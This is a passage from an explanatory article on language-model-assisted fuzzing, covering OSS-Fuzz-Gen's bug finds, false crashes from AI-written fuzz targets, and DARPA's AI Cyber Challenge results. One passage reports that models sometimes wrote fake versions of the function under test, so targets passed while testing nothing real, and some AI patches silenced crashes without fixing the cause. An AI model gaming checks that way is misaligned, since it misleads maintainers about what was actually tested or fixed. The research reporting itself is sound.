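| Main work of the project | Projects | Bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, writing or converting files or text in a defined format | GPAC (4), Open Babel (2), cJSON, Exiv2, hoextdown, HTSlib, libical, libplist, libucl, libyang | 14 |
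| Internet calls, including reading network messages | PJSIP (2) | 2 |
| Other work | CRoaring, GDBM, Hunspell, liblouis, OpenSSL, SQLite, Zstandard | 7 |

The formats in the first row range from video (GPAC) and image metadata (Exiv2) to chemical structures (Open Babel) and calendars (libical), so most of the known projects do a lot of parsing. But the table doesn't name the faulty functions, and a bug in a video library may be in code that runs after the file has been read. A bug in the last row may also be in a parser, since GDBM reads database files and Zstandard reads compressed ones.

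### An OpenSSL bug outside the parser

Google's main example was CVE-2024-9143, an out-of-bounds read and write in OpenSSL's arithmetic for one family of elliptic curves, which are used in encryption and digital signatures.

In this family, called GF(2^m), each number is a polynomial whose coefficients are all 0 or 1. When a result grows too large, the program reduces it with a fixed "field polynomial", such as x⁵ + x² + 1. OpenSSL stores this polynomial as the list of exponents 5, 2, 0. The 0 represents the constant term, 1, and the reduction code stops when it reaches this 0. A valid field polynomial always has a constant term. If a caller supplies the invalid polynomial x⁵ + x², the list has no 0, so the code reads past the end. It treats the values there as more exponents and uses them to calculate which memory to change.

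OpenSSL (2024) rated the bug "Low", its lowest severity. Certificates describe these curves in an encoding called X9.62, which cannot express a polynomial without a constant term, so no certificate can trigger the bug. To be vulnerable, an application would have to accept curve parameters in some "exotic" encoding from an untrusted source. The developers could not easily rule out an attacker running code in such an application, but they knew of no protocol that allowed the bad values. They added the fix to the source code, to ship with the next scheduled releases.

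Google wrote that the bug had probably been there for two decades and that existing human-written targets could not have found it. One possible reason is that the X9.62 encoding used in certificates cannot represent the bad polynomial, so a fuzzer that sends certificates to OpenSSL will never produce it. A target has to call the arithmetic functions more directly. Certificate parsing therefore shields this bug from attackers, and the AI-written target had to bypass that parsing to make what became the most prominent find by such a target.

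### Why covered code can still contain bugs

One of the 26 bugs was an out-of-bounds read in the JSON library cJSON. An AI-generated target for the affected function found it, although that function already had a human-written target. Google explained that line coverage doesn't capture every path and state, and that different flags and configurations can cause different behaviour.

Suppose a JSON parser takes a text and its length. Text in C usually ends with a zero byte, so one fuzz target adds a zero byte to the fuzzer's input, while another passes the input unchanged. The fuzzer tries `{"a":1,`, which ends after the comma. The parser reads the next byte to look for another name, without checking the length. In the first target, that byte is the added zero, and the parser rejects the text. In the second, it lies beyond the end of the buffer, and AddressSanitizer stops the program.

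Both targets execute the same lines of the parser, so a coverage report would show no difference. More fuzzing with the first target wouldn't help, because the fuzzer can't remove the zero byte. A second target for a fully covered function can therefore be worth having if it calls the function differently.

Coverage can be even more misleading when a tool counts whole functions. Lyu and colleagues describe a target that called deflate, zlib's main compression function, and deflate counted as covered. But the target never called the separate function that sets an optional file header, so the part of deflate that handles the header's extra data never ran, whatever bytes the fuzzer supplied.

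### Crashes caused by the target

AddressSanitizer can detect an illegal memory access, but it can't determine whether the library or the fuzz target was at fault. Lyu and colleagues give an example from libaom, an AV1 video library, in which an LLM-written target let the fuzzer choose between two image formats, I420 and I444. Both store an image as one block of brightness values and two blocks of colour values, but I420 keeps a quarter as many colour values. For an image of 16 by 16 pixels, each colour block takes 64 bytes in I420 and 256 in I444. The target always reserved the smaller amount. When the fuzzer chose I444, libaom read past the end of the 64 bytes, and the crash report pointed to a function deep inside the encoder. PromeFuzz, an earlier LLM-based fuzzing system, misclassified the crash as a bug in libaom.

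Measured rates of such false crashes vary widely. In *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025), Yang, Zhang and colleagues ran generated targets on 11 projects, most of them libraries for images, video, network traffic or other structured data. They found 15 real bugs and 43 false crashes, so about three in four crashes were false. The worst case was the image library libtiff, with one real bug and 11 false crashes. Some targets called internal functions before the library was ready, some released memory that the library still owned, and others passed impossible arguments, such as a wrong buffer size.

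Their system wrote targets for many internal functions, which makes such mistakes more likely. A developer can reasonably write an internal function to rely on its callers to check the data. A target that calls the function directly skips those checks and may cause a crash that is impossible in any real program.

The false-positive rate also depends on what researchers count as false. *Prompt Fuzzing for Fuzz Driver Generation* (2023), which describes the LLM-based system PromptFuzz, reports 30 valid bugs among 44 distinct crashes. It counts only six of the others as false because it attributes the remaining eight to library functions that failed to handle null pointers. A maintainer might well reject those eight too. The rate also varies between systems. In their 2026 comparison, Lyu and colleagues found that only 0.32% of the bugs PromeFuzz reported were real. For FuzzAgent, which examines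 the values in memory at the time of a crash, 102 of 128 candidates were real bugs, a false-positive rate of about 20%. Maintainers had acknowledged or fixed 90 of the 102.

Checking the target before fuzzing can further reduce the number of false reports. *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes QuartetFuzz, a system that tests its own targets with inputs meant to expose mistakes, such as a missing initialisation step or an ignored error code, and rejects targets that fail. The researchers sent 42 bug reports to 23 projects. Maintainers confirmed or fixed 29 and rejected two, a false-positive rate of 4.8% if the 11 undecided reports all turn out to be real. The system's checks had caught 44 crashes caused by its own targets before they were reported.

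People make these mistakes too. Sheng and colleagues used the same checks on 586 targets that OSS-Fuzz was already running and found 53 faults, of which maintainers confirmed 45. Some of the faults had hidden real bugs. Repairing one target revealed an out-of-bounds read that had been in OpenSSL's code for DES, an old encryption method, for more than 25 years.

A faulty target can also pass every test without testing the library. Yang and colleagues found that when models couldn't work out how to use a library, they sometimes wrote a fake version of the function they were supposed to test. The target then compiled and ran without crashing, but it was testing the model's own code. When the models had minimal information about the project, this happened in 24 of the 61 apparently successful targets from DeepSeek V3.2 and 10 of the 56 from GPT-5-Mini.

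Yang and colleagues then added a check for fakes and tested OSS-Fuzz-Gen with GPT-5-Mini on one function from each of 243 projects. OSS-Fuzz-Gen produced an acceptable target on the first attempt for 46% of the C functions and 39% of the C++ functions, and within three attempts for about 55% of both. The researchers' improved system reached 88% for C and 81% for C++. It cost an average of about 22 cents per successful function, compared with 6 cents for OSS-Fuzz-Gen.

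Google's own team has also tried two remedies for the problem in OSS-Fuzz-Gen, described in *FalseCrashReducer* (Amusuo, Liu and colleagues, 2025). One makes the model work out what a function requires of its inputs before it writes the target. The other examines the function's callers after a crash to judge whether the same failure could happen when the program starts from its normal entry point.

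False reports use up maintainers' time and goodwill. When Sheng and colleagues asked the maintainers of 50 OSS-Fuzz projects about working together on AI-generated targets, 58% never replied and 10% refused outright. Those who answered were mainly concerned about the number of false reports they had received from earlier automated tools.

### Logic bugs need a check in the target

A fuzz target that only passes bytes to a certificate parser and returns won't detect that the parser accepted an expired certificate, however good the coverage. To catch this bug, the target needs to check that the parser rejected the certificate.

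Finding the two bugs in Google's table that are not memory errors also required a way to detect them. A fuzzer can report a very slow regular expression as a time-out, and Jazzer, the fuzzer that OSS-Fuzz-Gen uses for Java, has built-in detectors for several dangerous operations. No general detector exists for a misread date or a field that the parser should have rejected.

A fuzz target can check for some bugs without being given the correct result for each input. For example, it can parse a document, write the result out, parse that output and compare the two parsed results. If they differ, the parser or the writer probably has a bug. The rule that they should match is an example of what testers call a metamorphic relation, which states how the results for related inputs should compare. A language model can write these rules into a target, but it can also get them wrong.

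*Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a fuzz target for YAML, a text format for configuration files, that crashed 141 times, always at the same assertion. After consulting the YAML specification, the researchers concluded that the assertion was wrong because the rule it checked doesn't always hold for block scalars, YAML's notation for text that runs over several lines. They gave ChatGPT the target, an explanation of the mistake and an input that triggered it. The revised target crashed another 162 times in three hours, again at a single assertion. A false report of a memory error at least involves a real illegal access, but here the only evidence of a bug was the model's mistaken rule.

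### The project since 2024

In October 2025, the table on Google's project page listed 30 bugs, only four more than in November 2024. Development had continued, and Ecosyste.ms' *oss-fuzz-gen* recorded 742 changes to the code by about August 2025, 420 of them from the previous year. Human review may explain part of the slow growth. In 2024 Google wrote that more vulnerabilities were probably hidden in its results, and that it did not yet trust automatic triage enough to do without people.

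Google had also hoped to automate the last step, fixing the bugs. Kilian and Ingram announced in *From Finding to Fixing* (July 2026) that OSS-Fuzz would send crash details to CodeMender, the Google DeepMind tool that also checks changes to Chrome, and attach the resulting patches to its bug reports. The patches are limited to memory-safety bugs in C and C++. Google engineers review each one during the trial period, and projects that restrict AI-written code don't receive any. Kilian and Ingram contrast OSS-Fuzz's "near-zero false positive rate" with the many false reports from AI agents that only scan code. That rate is for the whole service and doesn't apply to newly generated targets, which can produce many false crashes before anyone reviews them.

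## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge: the planted bugs

Google's reports on Big Sleep and OSS-Fuzz-Gen list successes, but nobody knows how many bugs the two systems missed. A competition with planted bugs can measure how many a system misses, because the organisers know which bugs they planted. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran such a competition, the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), from 2023 to 2025. Teams built cyber reasoning systems that had to find, prove and patch bugs in real open-source projects without human help.

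At the semifinal in August 2024, which cut the field from 42 teams to seven, the systems found 37% of the planted bugs and patched 25%, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Team Atlanta's system also found a real null-pointer dereference in SQLite, which led Google's Big Sleep team to look for bugs in SQLite too.

### The final of 2025

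In the final, whose results DARPA announced in August 2025, seven systems ran for about 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 in language model credits, and nobody could touch a system once the round had begun. The systems had no open internet access. *ATLANTIS* (2025), Team Atlanta's paper on its own system, lists approved commercial language models and the resources needed to build the system as the only exceptions.

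The most detailed analysis comes from Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, who had the organisers' data and the code of all seven systems. Several of them belonged to Team Atlanta, which won, and others worked for Kudu Dynamics, which organised the competition.

By one count, the challenge had 48 scored tasks, based on 14 projects in C and 10 in Java. In 16 "full scan" tasks, a system received a project's source code and searched all of it. In 32 "delta scan" tasks, it also received the diff of a recent change and looked for bugs that the change had introduced. The changes that contained a planted bug were between 163 and 1,407 lines long.

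Every scored task came with working fuzz targets, from one for the video decoder dav1d to 55 for nDPI, which identifies types of network traffic. The systems therefore didn't have to write fuzz targets, which is the work OSS-Fuzz-Gen automates. Every PoV had to go through one of the supplied targets.

A PoV earned up to 2 points and a patch up to 6, and both lost up to half their value as time passed. Systems could also earn points by judging bug reports from code scanners and by correctly linking PoVs, patches and reports about the same bug. Teams that submitted many wrong answers lost part of their score.

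These conditions made finding bugs easier than in ordinary research on an unfamiliar program. Most tasks were known in advance to contain a bug that a supplied target could reach and a sanitizer or similar check would detect.

### Parsers among the projects

Parsing software dominated the final. The table groups the 17 projects with planted bugs by their main work.

| Main work | Projects (planted bugs) | Total |
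|---|---|---|
| Documents and markup | PDFBox (9), POI (7), libxml2 (1), Tika (1) | 18 |
| Images, colour and video | libexif (2), Little CMS (2), dav1d (1), libavif (1) | 6 |
| Compressed files and archives | Commons Compress (5), XZ (1) | 6 |
| Analysis of network packets | Wireshark (12) | 12 |
| Other work | curl (6), shadowsocks-libev (5), systemd (4), mongoose (3), FreeRDP (2), Log4j (1) | 21 |

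The first four rows contain 42 of the 63 planted bugs, or two-thirds. Some bugs in the last row were in parsers too. All five in shadowsocks-libev, a network proxy, were in one function that parses JSON. AIxCC's *Littoral Bonsai*, the organisers' notes on the systemd task, describes a bug in the parser for udev rules, which determine how Linux handles devices. But projects that read files also contain other code. The libavif bug involved colour conversion, and some AI-written patches went wrong because they added checks to the parsing code instead.

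The organisers wrote most of the bugs by hand, taking ideas from old ones, so that a language model couldn't recall the answer from its training data. The bugs varied widely in realism. One of the two in libexif, which reads the information that cameras store with photographs, recreated a real mistake. According to AIxCC's notes, the library's author had introduced a buffer overflow while adjusting a parser, OSS-Fuzz detected it immediately, and he fixed it the next day. For the XML parser libxml2, the organisers imitated a developer who adds code that is harmless by itself but unsafe because of assumptions in the surrounding code. According to AIxCC's notes, this was meant to test whether a system looked beyond the changed lines.

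The bugs in curl, a program and library for transferring data, were cruder. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, reviewed them in *AIxCC curl details* (2025). Three of the six were null-pointer errors in protocols the organisers had invented, including one called "totallyfineprotocl". He thought the bugs "rather straight forward" and suspected that many newer tools could find them. Zhang and colleagues also mention several planted backdoors labelled with the word "flag", as in hacking contests.

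The models may have been trained on descriptions of at least one of the bugs. The Log4j task used code from July 2013 and contained an expression-injection flaw that looks like Log4Shell, a notorious vulnerability that became public in 2021. Any recent language model will have been trained on text about Log4Shell.

### Two ways to produce a PoV

Zhang and colleagues divide the systems' bug-finding methods into two pipelines. One improves an ordinary fuzzer. Before the final, five teams had collected seed files from public sources and prepared ways to match them to the right fuzz targets. During the final, language models read the fuzz target to work out which format it takes, then wrote more seeds. In some systems, when the fuzzer couldn't get past a piece of code, a model read that code and wrote an input to get past it.

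Every team that used models in this way had them write Python programs that generate the input, instead of the input itself. Like the scripts in Naptime, these programs could calculate lengths and checksums exactly. Three teams also had models write grammars, input generators or mutators, the routines a fuzzer uses to change a file. A mutator written for a particular format can replace a whole field and update its recorded length.

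In the other pipeline, the model looks for the bug directly. The system first lists candidates, which are places in the code that a model or a conventional scanner has flagged as suspicious. Many are false alarms, so the system ranks or filters them. Theori's RoboDuck, for example, used the probabilities that a model assigned to its own answers as a measure of confidence. An agent then tries to write a PoV for a candidate, using the source code and, depending on the system, the chain of calls leading to the suspicious code, coverage data and a debugger. Three teams split this work between two agents, one to produce an input that reached the suspicious code and another to adjust that input until it triggered the fault.

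Each pipeline can use the other's output. Suppose a model flags a possible bug in how a parser handles records with a length below 4. It writes a file with a correct magic number, checksum and header, but mistakenly sets the record's length to exactly 4. The parser subtracts 4, copies 0 bytes and continues normally. The file fails as a PoV but is an excellent seed, because the fuzzer only has to change the 4 to a smaller number. Five systems gave their models' failed and partly successful inputs to the fuzzer. In three systems, the fuzzer also reported back which code it had reached and passed on inputs that had reached a suspicious place without causing a fault there.

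### How the systems differed

Team Atlanta's Atlantis combined as many methods as possible. Several independent bug-finding modules shared their seeds, and eight agents worked on patches. Atlantis was also the only system with concolic execution, which tracks how the input affects each decision in the program and calculates which bytes would reverse it. *AIxCC finals* (2025), a comparison by the rival Trail of Bits, describes how Atlantis used language models to write mutators and input generators suited to typical bugs in C or Java.

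Trail of Bits, a security company, used language models more sparingly in Buttercup. Its engineers broke each task into fixed steps and used a model only where conventional tools fell short. They also avoided the most expensive reasoning models because they believed a mid-priced model could handle a well-defined step.

RoboDuck's agents had much more freedom. The whole system was organized around bug candidates, from the first suspicion to the PoV, the patch and the final report.

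FuzzingBrain, from the team All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, was simple in structure, with 23 strategies, each in its own Python script. AI wrote over 90% of the code. The system did little to improve its fuzzers beyond running them in parallel. According to Trail of Bits, about 90% of its proofs of vulnerability came directly from language models, and it ran thousands of agents at once to compensate for their unreliability.

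The table gives the results and spending that Zhang and colleagues report.

| System | Final score | Points for PoVs | Points for patches | Spent on models | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 392.8 | 79.6 | 171.0 | $29,400 | $103,300 |
| Buttercup | 219.4 | 52.4 | 100.9 | $21,100 | $39,600 |
| RoboDuck | 210.7 | 54.3 | 101.6 | $11,500 | $31,800 |
| FuzzingBrain | 153.7 | 52.3 | 68.8 | $12,200 | $75,400 |
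| Artiphishell | 135.9 | 47.8 | 54.3 | $2,900 | $57,800 |
| BugBuster | 105.0 | 70.1 | 14.2 | $1,100 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1.5 | 4.9 | $600 | $7,800 |

BugBuster, from the academic team 42-b3yond-6ug, finished sixth but came second in points for PoVs. It lost most of its patch points because of a fault in its submission software. It relied on fuzzing and conventional program analysis, and used language models only for supporting work such as writing seeds. At least under these rules, a team could be very successful at finding planted bugs with about $1,100 of model use.

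The scores also reflect how long each system kept running, so a low score doesn't show that a system's method of finding bugs was weak. Buttercup and RoboDuck had almost stopped scoring by the middle of the final. Zhang and colleagues suspect the cause was a Wireshark task whose compiled files took up about a terabyte, enough to crash a system that managed its disks badly. Lacrosse's central scheduling computer ran out of memory early on. Even Atlantis silently failed on every task that involved POI, a Java library for Microsoft Office files.

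### The totals

Together, the seven systems found 54 planted bugs and patched 43. These totals exclude some real, unplanted bugs that they also found. A bug counts as found if any system found it, so a typical system found fewer than 54.

DARPA originally gave the number of planted bugs as 70. The systems found 54 and patched 43, which would be 77% and 61% of that total. The competition's administrator later determined that the correct number was 63, the figure that Zhang and colleagues also use. DARPA corrected its announcement, which raised the shares to 86% and 68%. In one place, the corrected text still wrongly describes the 68% as a share of the vulnerabilities identified. The systems patched 80% of the planted bugs they found.

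Another figure in the announcement also needs care. DARPA put the average cost per competition task at about $152 and contrasted it with bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay for reported bugs, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. AIxCC's results slides define the $152 as the cost of one success of any kind, whether a PoV, a patch, a correctly judged report or a set of linked results. They put total spending at $359,000, which implies about 2,360 successes:

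$359,000 ÷ $152 ≈ 2,360

There were only 63 bugs to find, so most of these must have been duplicates. Total spending was about $6,650 for each of the 54 bugs found, including the cost of patching.

### Plain fuzzing as a control

Every finalist ran ordinary fuzzers alongside its language models, so the total of 54 doesn't measure what the models contributed. Zhang and colleagues tested how many planted bugs a fuzzer could find without a language model. For each target, they ran fuzzers in parallel on 16 processor cores for up to six hours, with the settings that OSS-Fuzz used in the final. They did this three times and counted a bug as found if any run found it. The experiment took 8,906 CPU-hours.

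| Language | Planted bugs | Found by plain fuzzing | Missed by plain fuzzing but found by a system | Found by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40 | 30 | 8 | 2 |
| Java | 23 | 4 | 14 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 34 | 22 | 7 |

Plain fuzzing found 54% of the planted bugs, including three-quarters of those in C. The second and third columns of results add up to 56 bugs, two more than the 54 that DARPA credits to the systems, evidently because no team got credit for two bugs that a plain fuzzer could find.

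The high figure for C partly reflects the competition's design. Wireshark, shadowsocks-libev and systemd account for 21 of the 40 bugs in C, and most of these were easy for a fuzzer. The organisers had intended them to test whether systems could write patches and recognise duplicates. Java was harder because its inputs, such as XML, have to satisfy more semantic rules, and because many of the bugs made a program run too long or use too much memory, which fuzzers handle poorly. The Java projects also came with worse seed inputs.

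The comparison is not perfectly fair to either side. The researchers ran the fuzzer only on targets they knew to contain a bug, whereas the systems had to divide their resources among many targets and several tasks. But the fuzzer ran for only six hours, which is short for fuzzing, and lacked the seed collections that some teams had prepared. Zhang and colleagues call the control an approximation and note that longer runs or another fuzzer might have found more.

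The researchers also didn't run the systems without the language models, so they could not measure the models' contribution directly. Six of the seven systems each found 7 to 16 bugs that the control missed. The researchers attribute this largely to the models, since model-written inputs were the most common addition to plain fuzzing. Buttercup, RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain are evidence for this, because all three consisted mostly of basic fuzzing and language models.

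BugBuster, however, had no agent for writing PoVs. It must be one of the six successful systems, because Lacrosse scored for only one bug, so it found at least seven of the harder bugs with seeds, fuzzers and program analysis. A fuzzer can evidently find some bugs without a language model locating the fault, as long as the model or a person gives it a good starting file.

Of the 22 bugs that only the systems found, 15 came from delta scans, a disproportionate share given that these scans contained 30 of the 63 planted bugs. In delta scans, a diff pointed to the relevant change, and the changed code was at most about 1,400 lines long. Big Sleep received the same kind of help for SQLite in 2024. The other seven bugs are better evidence that a system can search a whole project, although the systems had the fuzz targets for those too.

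Atlantis and BugBuster also used directed fuzzing, which steers a fuzzer towards chosen lines of code, but neither found a delta-scan bug that the systems without directed fuzzing had missed. Knowing the location was not enough, because the difficult part was constructing an input that satisfied all the conditions for reaching those lines.

### Inputs that a fuzzer rarely stumbles on

One example comes from an invented curl protocol. The fuzz target for curl takes its input as type-length-value (TLV) records. Each record contains a number for the kind of data, a number for its length, and the data itself, such as a web address or the server's reply. If a fuzzer inserts a byte into the reply without raising its stated length, the target starts reading the next record one byte too early and misreads everything that follows. A model can read these rules in the target's source code and write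 a script that calculates every length.

For another curl bug, the organisers added a parser for the X-Powered-By header, in which a web server names the software it runs on. The parser copied the header's value into a 64-byte buffer without checking its length. To trigger the overflow, an input must contain valid TLV records, an HTTP reply inside one of them, the exact header name and a value too long for the buffer.

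This bug appears to be among those that Zhang and colleagues say the systems found and plain fuzzing missed. The systems also had to handle an indirect call, in which the program reads which function to call from a variable as it runs. A tool that only searches the source for the function's name can't determine where such a call leads, but the models inferred the connection from the surrounding code.

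Formats can also be nested. A PDF file may contain an interactive form written in XML, using a standard called XFA. To reach the code in PDFBox that reads these forms, a file has to be acceptable as a PDF and contain acceptable XML in the right place. Random changes to an ordinary PDF are very unlikely to add an XFA form. A model can work out the structure of both formats from the source code and write a script that creates a PDF with an XFA form inside it.

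In another PDFBox task, the obstacle was zlib compression, because random changes to compressed data usually corrupt it. A script written by a model can create the content and then compress it, so every version unpacks correctly.

Regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text, caused a similar problem in Commons Compress and POI. Suppose a parser processes a field only if it matches the pattern `rev-[0-9]+;`, which means "rev-", one or more digits and a semicolon. The parser rejects "rev-12", which lacks only the semicolon, just as it rejects "hello", so coverage gives the fuzzer little indication that it should keep "rev-12". A language model can read the pattern and write "rev-12;" directly.

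Zhang and colleagues found the same ability in tasks that required a calculation to give the right result or text to pass through Unicode normalisation, which converts different encodings of the same character into one. In all these cases, the model read the rules in the source code. If the program had been closed-source, the model would have had to infer the rules from the program's behaviour, which is harder.

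### Logic bugs with a built-in detector

Judging by the classifications in *SoK*, 10 of the 23 planted Java bugs let an input make the program do something it should not, such as writing a file outside its allowed folder, contacting a server or running a command. Every memory access was legal, so these are logic bugs. Several were in how a parser interpreted names or references in a file.

Path traversal is the simplest case. An archive stores a name for each file inside it, and the name can include a folder. In many systems, two dots stand for the folder above, so a program that unpacks `../notes.txt` may put the file outside the destination folder. The program has to reject such names. In one Commons Compress task, they were harder to detect because of URL encoding, which can write a slash as `%2F`. If the program checks `..%2Fnotes.txt` before decoding it, it finds no slash and accepts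 the name, which decoding then turns into `../notes.txt`. The fix is to decode the name before checking it.

Two planted PDFBox bugs involved XML entities. An entity is an abbreviation defined in an XML document, and its content may come from another file or a web address. If a parser follows these references in an untrusted document, an attacker can make it read private files or contact servers on an internal network. XML parsers have settings that disable this, but the two bugs left the parser insecurely configured.

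Neither kind of bug normally crashes a program, so the systems depended on the detectors built into Jazzer, the Java fuzzer. These monitor sensitive operations, such as opening a file or a network connection, and stop the program when the fuzzer's input determines the operation's target. A logic bug then produces as clear a signal as a memory error, and a system can submit the input as a PoV.

Jazzer gives a signal only for the few well-known types of bug its developers anticipated, and the competition's results for logic bugs apply only to those types.

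### Bugs the systems missed

The two C bugs that neither the systems nor plain fuzzing found were both in curl's invented protocols, and both were null-pointer errors that Stenberg considered straightforward. The mistakes are easy to see in the code, but an input must pass through a series of transformations to reach them. One bug required data scrambled with bit operations, and the other required data encrypted with AES and encoded in Base64. A single error at any step ruins the result, and the models' errors accumulated from step to step. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models could use tools to check each step.

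A Java fuzz target for extracting text from PDFs contained six planted bugs, four that made the program run too long and two that exhausted its memory. One of the slow bugs was easy to trigger and ended the run each time the fuzzer hit it, so the fuzzer never reached two of the others. A person would fix the first bug and continue testing, but no system tried to patch the program during fuzzing to get past such a bug.

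Time-outs are also hard to tell apart. A sanitizer identifies the line where a memory error occurred, but different time-outs in this target produced almost identical reports. The systems discarded reports that looked like duplicates, so they treated separate bugs as one.

The same problem affected the five shadowsocks-libev bugs, all reads past the end of a buffer in the function json_parse_ex. They differed only in the line where they occurred, and some systems compared crashes by function, so they treated all five as one. This lowered their PoV count, but it matters less to a maintainer who will correct the whole function anyway. Three systems patched some of these bugs without a PoV because their models found the same mistake in several places and fixed those places together.

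Other misses came from small differences in how the systems and the organisers tested an input. A planted bug in dav1d was a signed integer overflow, which UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer detects and AddressSanitizer doesn't. Several teams had included the right sanitizer, but only Buttercup handled the bug correctly. A bug in systemd caused a crash only when the target ran twice in a row. The organisers ran each submitted input 100 times, but some systems ran it only once, detected no crash and discarded a valid PoV.

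Plain fuzzing under laboratory conditions found the shadowsocks-libev, dav1d and systemd bugs, so these misses were failures of software engineering. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system could have finished in the top three by reliably combining plain fuzzing with a simple patching agent.

### Patches that pass the tests

DARPA reports that teams took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. Before submitting, a typical system checked that the program still compiled, the PoV no longer worked and the project's own tests passed. These checks let many bad patches through. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted bugs to two general patching agents. Among the patches that passed every automatic check, experts rejected 26 of 57 from one agent and 20 of 53 from the other, Anthropic's Claude Code.

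The best systems in the final did better, with 83.8% of Atlantis's patches and 79.2% of Buttercup's correct. All of Artiphishell's patches were correct, probably in part because it filtered them strictly, which included five minutes of fuzzing after each repair. RoboDuck's rate was 31.7% and FuzzingBrain's was 23.3%, mainly because each submitted a burst of invalid patches for one or two tasks.

Some wrong patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause, for instance by limiting how many times a loop could run when the bug was that the loop never finished. For one Wireshark bug, the patching agents confused the length a packet declares with the length the program had already verified. A patch that relies on the declared length may stop the one PoV used to test it but still fail on another packet with a false length.

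## Unplanted bugs found by the challenge's systems

The systems also found some bugs in the final's software that nobody had planted. According to Zhang and colleagues, eight of the 48 scored tasks had no planted bug and were included only for finding unplanted ones. In the delta scans without planted bugs, the diffs were much less help in locating bugs because they ranged from about 3,200 lines to over a million, all much longer than any diff with a planted bug.

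### Three counts

DARPA announced 18 real vulnerabilities in August 2025. Zhang and colleagues, who had the organisers' database, reported 25 in 10 projects in 2026. Woeste reported 27 in *Hack to the Future* in May 2026. Woeste works for the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), which helped check the bugs and report them to maintainers.

The totals differ at least partly because they count different things. DARPA published its figure when it announced the winners, before the outside checks were complete. Zhang and colleagues counted distinct vulnerabilities. Woeste counted candidate issues that engineers at Ada Logics, a security company chosen by OSTIF, had reproduced. People can also count the same crashes as different numbers of bugs, as happened with the five planted bugs in shadowsocks-libev, so the increase from 25 to 27 doesn't necessarily mean that anyone found two more.

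A few of the 63 "planted" bugs were real bugs that the organisers had come across while preparing the competition or taken from unreported OSS-Fuzz results.

Woeste names six affected projects: curl, the proxy shadowsocks-libev, the colour library Little CMS, the network library mongoose, and two Java projects, HertzBeat and healthcare-data-harmonization. The two Java projects had no planted bugs. She mentions findings in Apache POI that did not count as security bugs but doesn't include it in her list, so the list may also leave out other projects with only such findings.

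Several of these projects do a lot of parsing, but we can't tell from their names how many of the bugs were in parsers. Zhang and colleagues left details of the bugs out of their paper because some were still unpatched. The competition's rules do limit the kinds of bugs these could be, since each one had to cause a crash or another detectable failure through a supplied fuzz target.

All seven systems found at least one real bug, even Lacrosse, which had scored for only one planted bug. FuzzingBrain's team reports that its system found six, including two that no other team found, one in C and one in Java. The systems patched 12 of the 25 real bugs, or 48%, compared with 80% of the planted bugs they found.

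### The outside triage

Ada Logics reproduced all 27 issues, but not all of them were security bugs that still needed fixing. Woeste describes three other outcomes without saying how many issues fell into each.

Some issues were outside the project's threat model, its statement of which failures it treats as security problems. Apache POI, for example, tells its users to "expect any type of Exception when processing documents". Java code throws an exception to report that an operation failed, and the program that called POI is supposed to handle it. A fuzzer may record an unhandled exception as a crash, but POI's developers consider it normal behaviour for a damaged file. Woeste suggests that cyber reasoning systems should read a project's documentation before reporting anything.

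OSS-Fuzz had already found one of the issues, which the project had not yet fixed. Maintainers had fixed others between the competition and the triage. Woeste thinks this was probably because the AIxCC teams had given the projects the fuzz targets before triage began, and fuzzing with them exposed the same bugs again.

If so, ordinary fuzzing could find at least some of these bugs once it had the right target. The organisers had also worked with the OSS-Fuzz team to add important projects to OSS-Fuzz, so some of the code may have had little fuzzing before. The 25 unplanted bugs are more realistic than the planted ones because nobody designed them for a competition, but the systems reached them through the same supplied targets. They also can't be used to calculate a detection rate, as the planted bugs can.

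### FuzzingBrain's 62 reports

After the final, DARPA and the health research agency ARPA-H offered the teams another $1.4 million to apply their systems to software used in critical infrastructure. By the end of this round in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects and earned $830,000, according to Cybersecurity Dive. That is $10,000 per vulnerability, although the article describes $10,000 as the maximum per project.

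The most detailed published list of later finds is for FuzzingBrain, which had reported 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects by February 2026. Maintainers had confirmed 43 and fixed 36.

In this campaign the team chose the projects, and a language model analyzed their functions and wrote new fuzz targets, so the team did not depend on existing ones. The fuzzer libFuzzer then typically ran each target for at least 20 hours with AddressSanitizer. Before reporting a crash, the team checked that the target was correct, called the library properly, entered it at a legitimate point and did not bypass a security boundary. The team reports a false-positive rate below 5%.

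The team writes that most of its findings were in parsing code. Its descriptions support this, but they also include bugs elsewhere.

| Where the bug appears to be | Examples |
|---|---|
| Parsers for files and text formats | OpenLDAP's reader for directory entries, PDFBox's font and character-map parsers, CUPS's parser for printer descriptions |
| Parsers for network messages | Mongoose's reader for MQTT message properties, a JSON decoder for the industrial protocol OPC-UA |
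| Other code | Scene-change detection in the video library OpenH264, creation of file headers in the compressor UPX, a login redirect in CUPS |
| Fuzz targets | Two of the six CUPS bugs, judging by function names that begin with "fuzz_" |

The last row means that the 62 may include mistakes in testing code that no user runs. The list also includes some logic bugs. Two reports on BusyBox, a set of small Unix programs, concern tar archives whose links could lead outside the destination folder. Maintainers had not confirmed either report when the team published its list.

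### Two bugs in code that reads input

Apache Avro, a format for storing and exchanging data, had a length bug like the ones in SQLite. Avro writes a string as a length followed by that many bytes. It encodes 0 as 0, −1 as 1, 1 as 2 and −2 as 3, so that small positive and negative numbers both take little space. A byte with the value 1 at the start of a string therefore gives it a length of −1. Avro's parser didn't reject this negative length before reserving memory. If C code passes −1 to a memory-reserving function that expects an unsigned 64-bit number, the code requests 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, or about 18 billion billion.

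A similar bug affected the sizes of data blocks. FuzzingBrain attributes both bugs to Avro's Java implementation but describes the failures as "allocation-size-too-big", AddressSanitizer's name for an error in C or C++ programs, so the bugs may have been in Avro's C library. Avro's developers fixed both.

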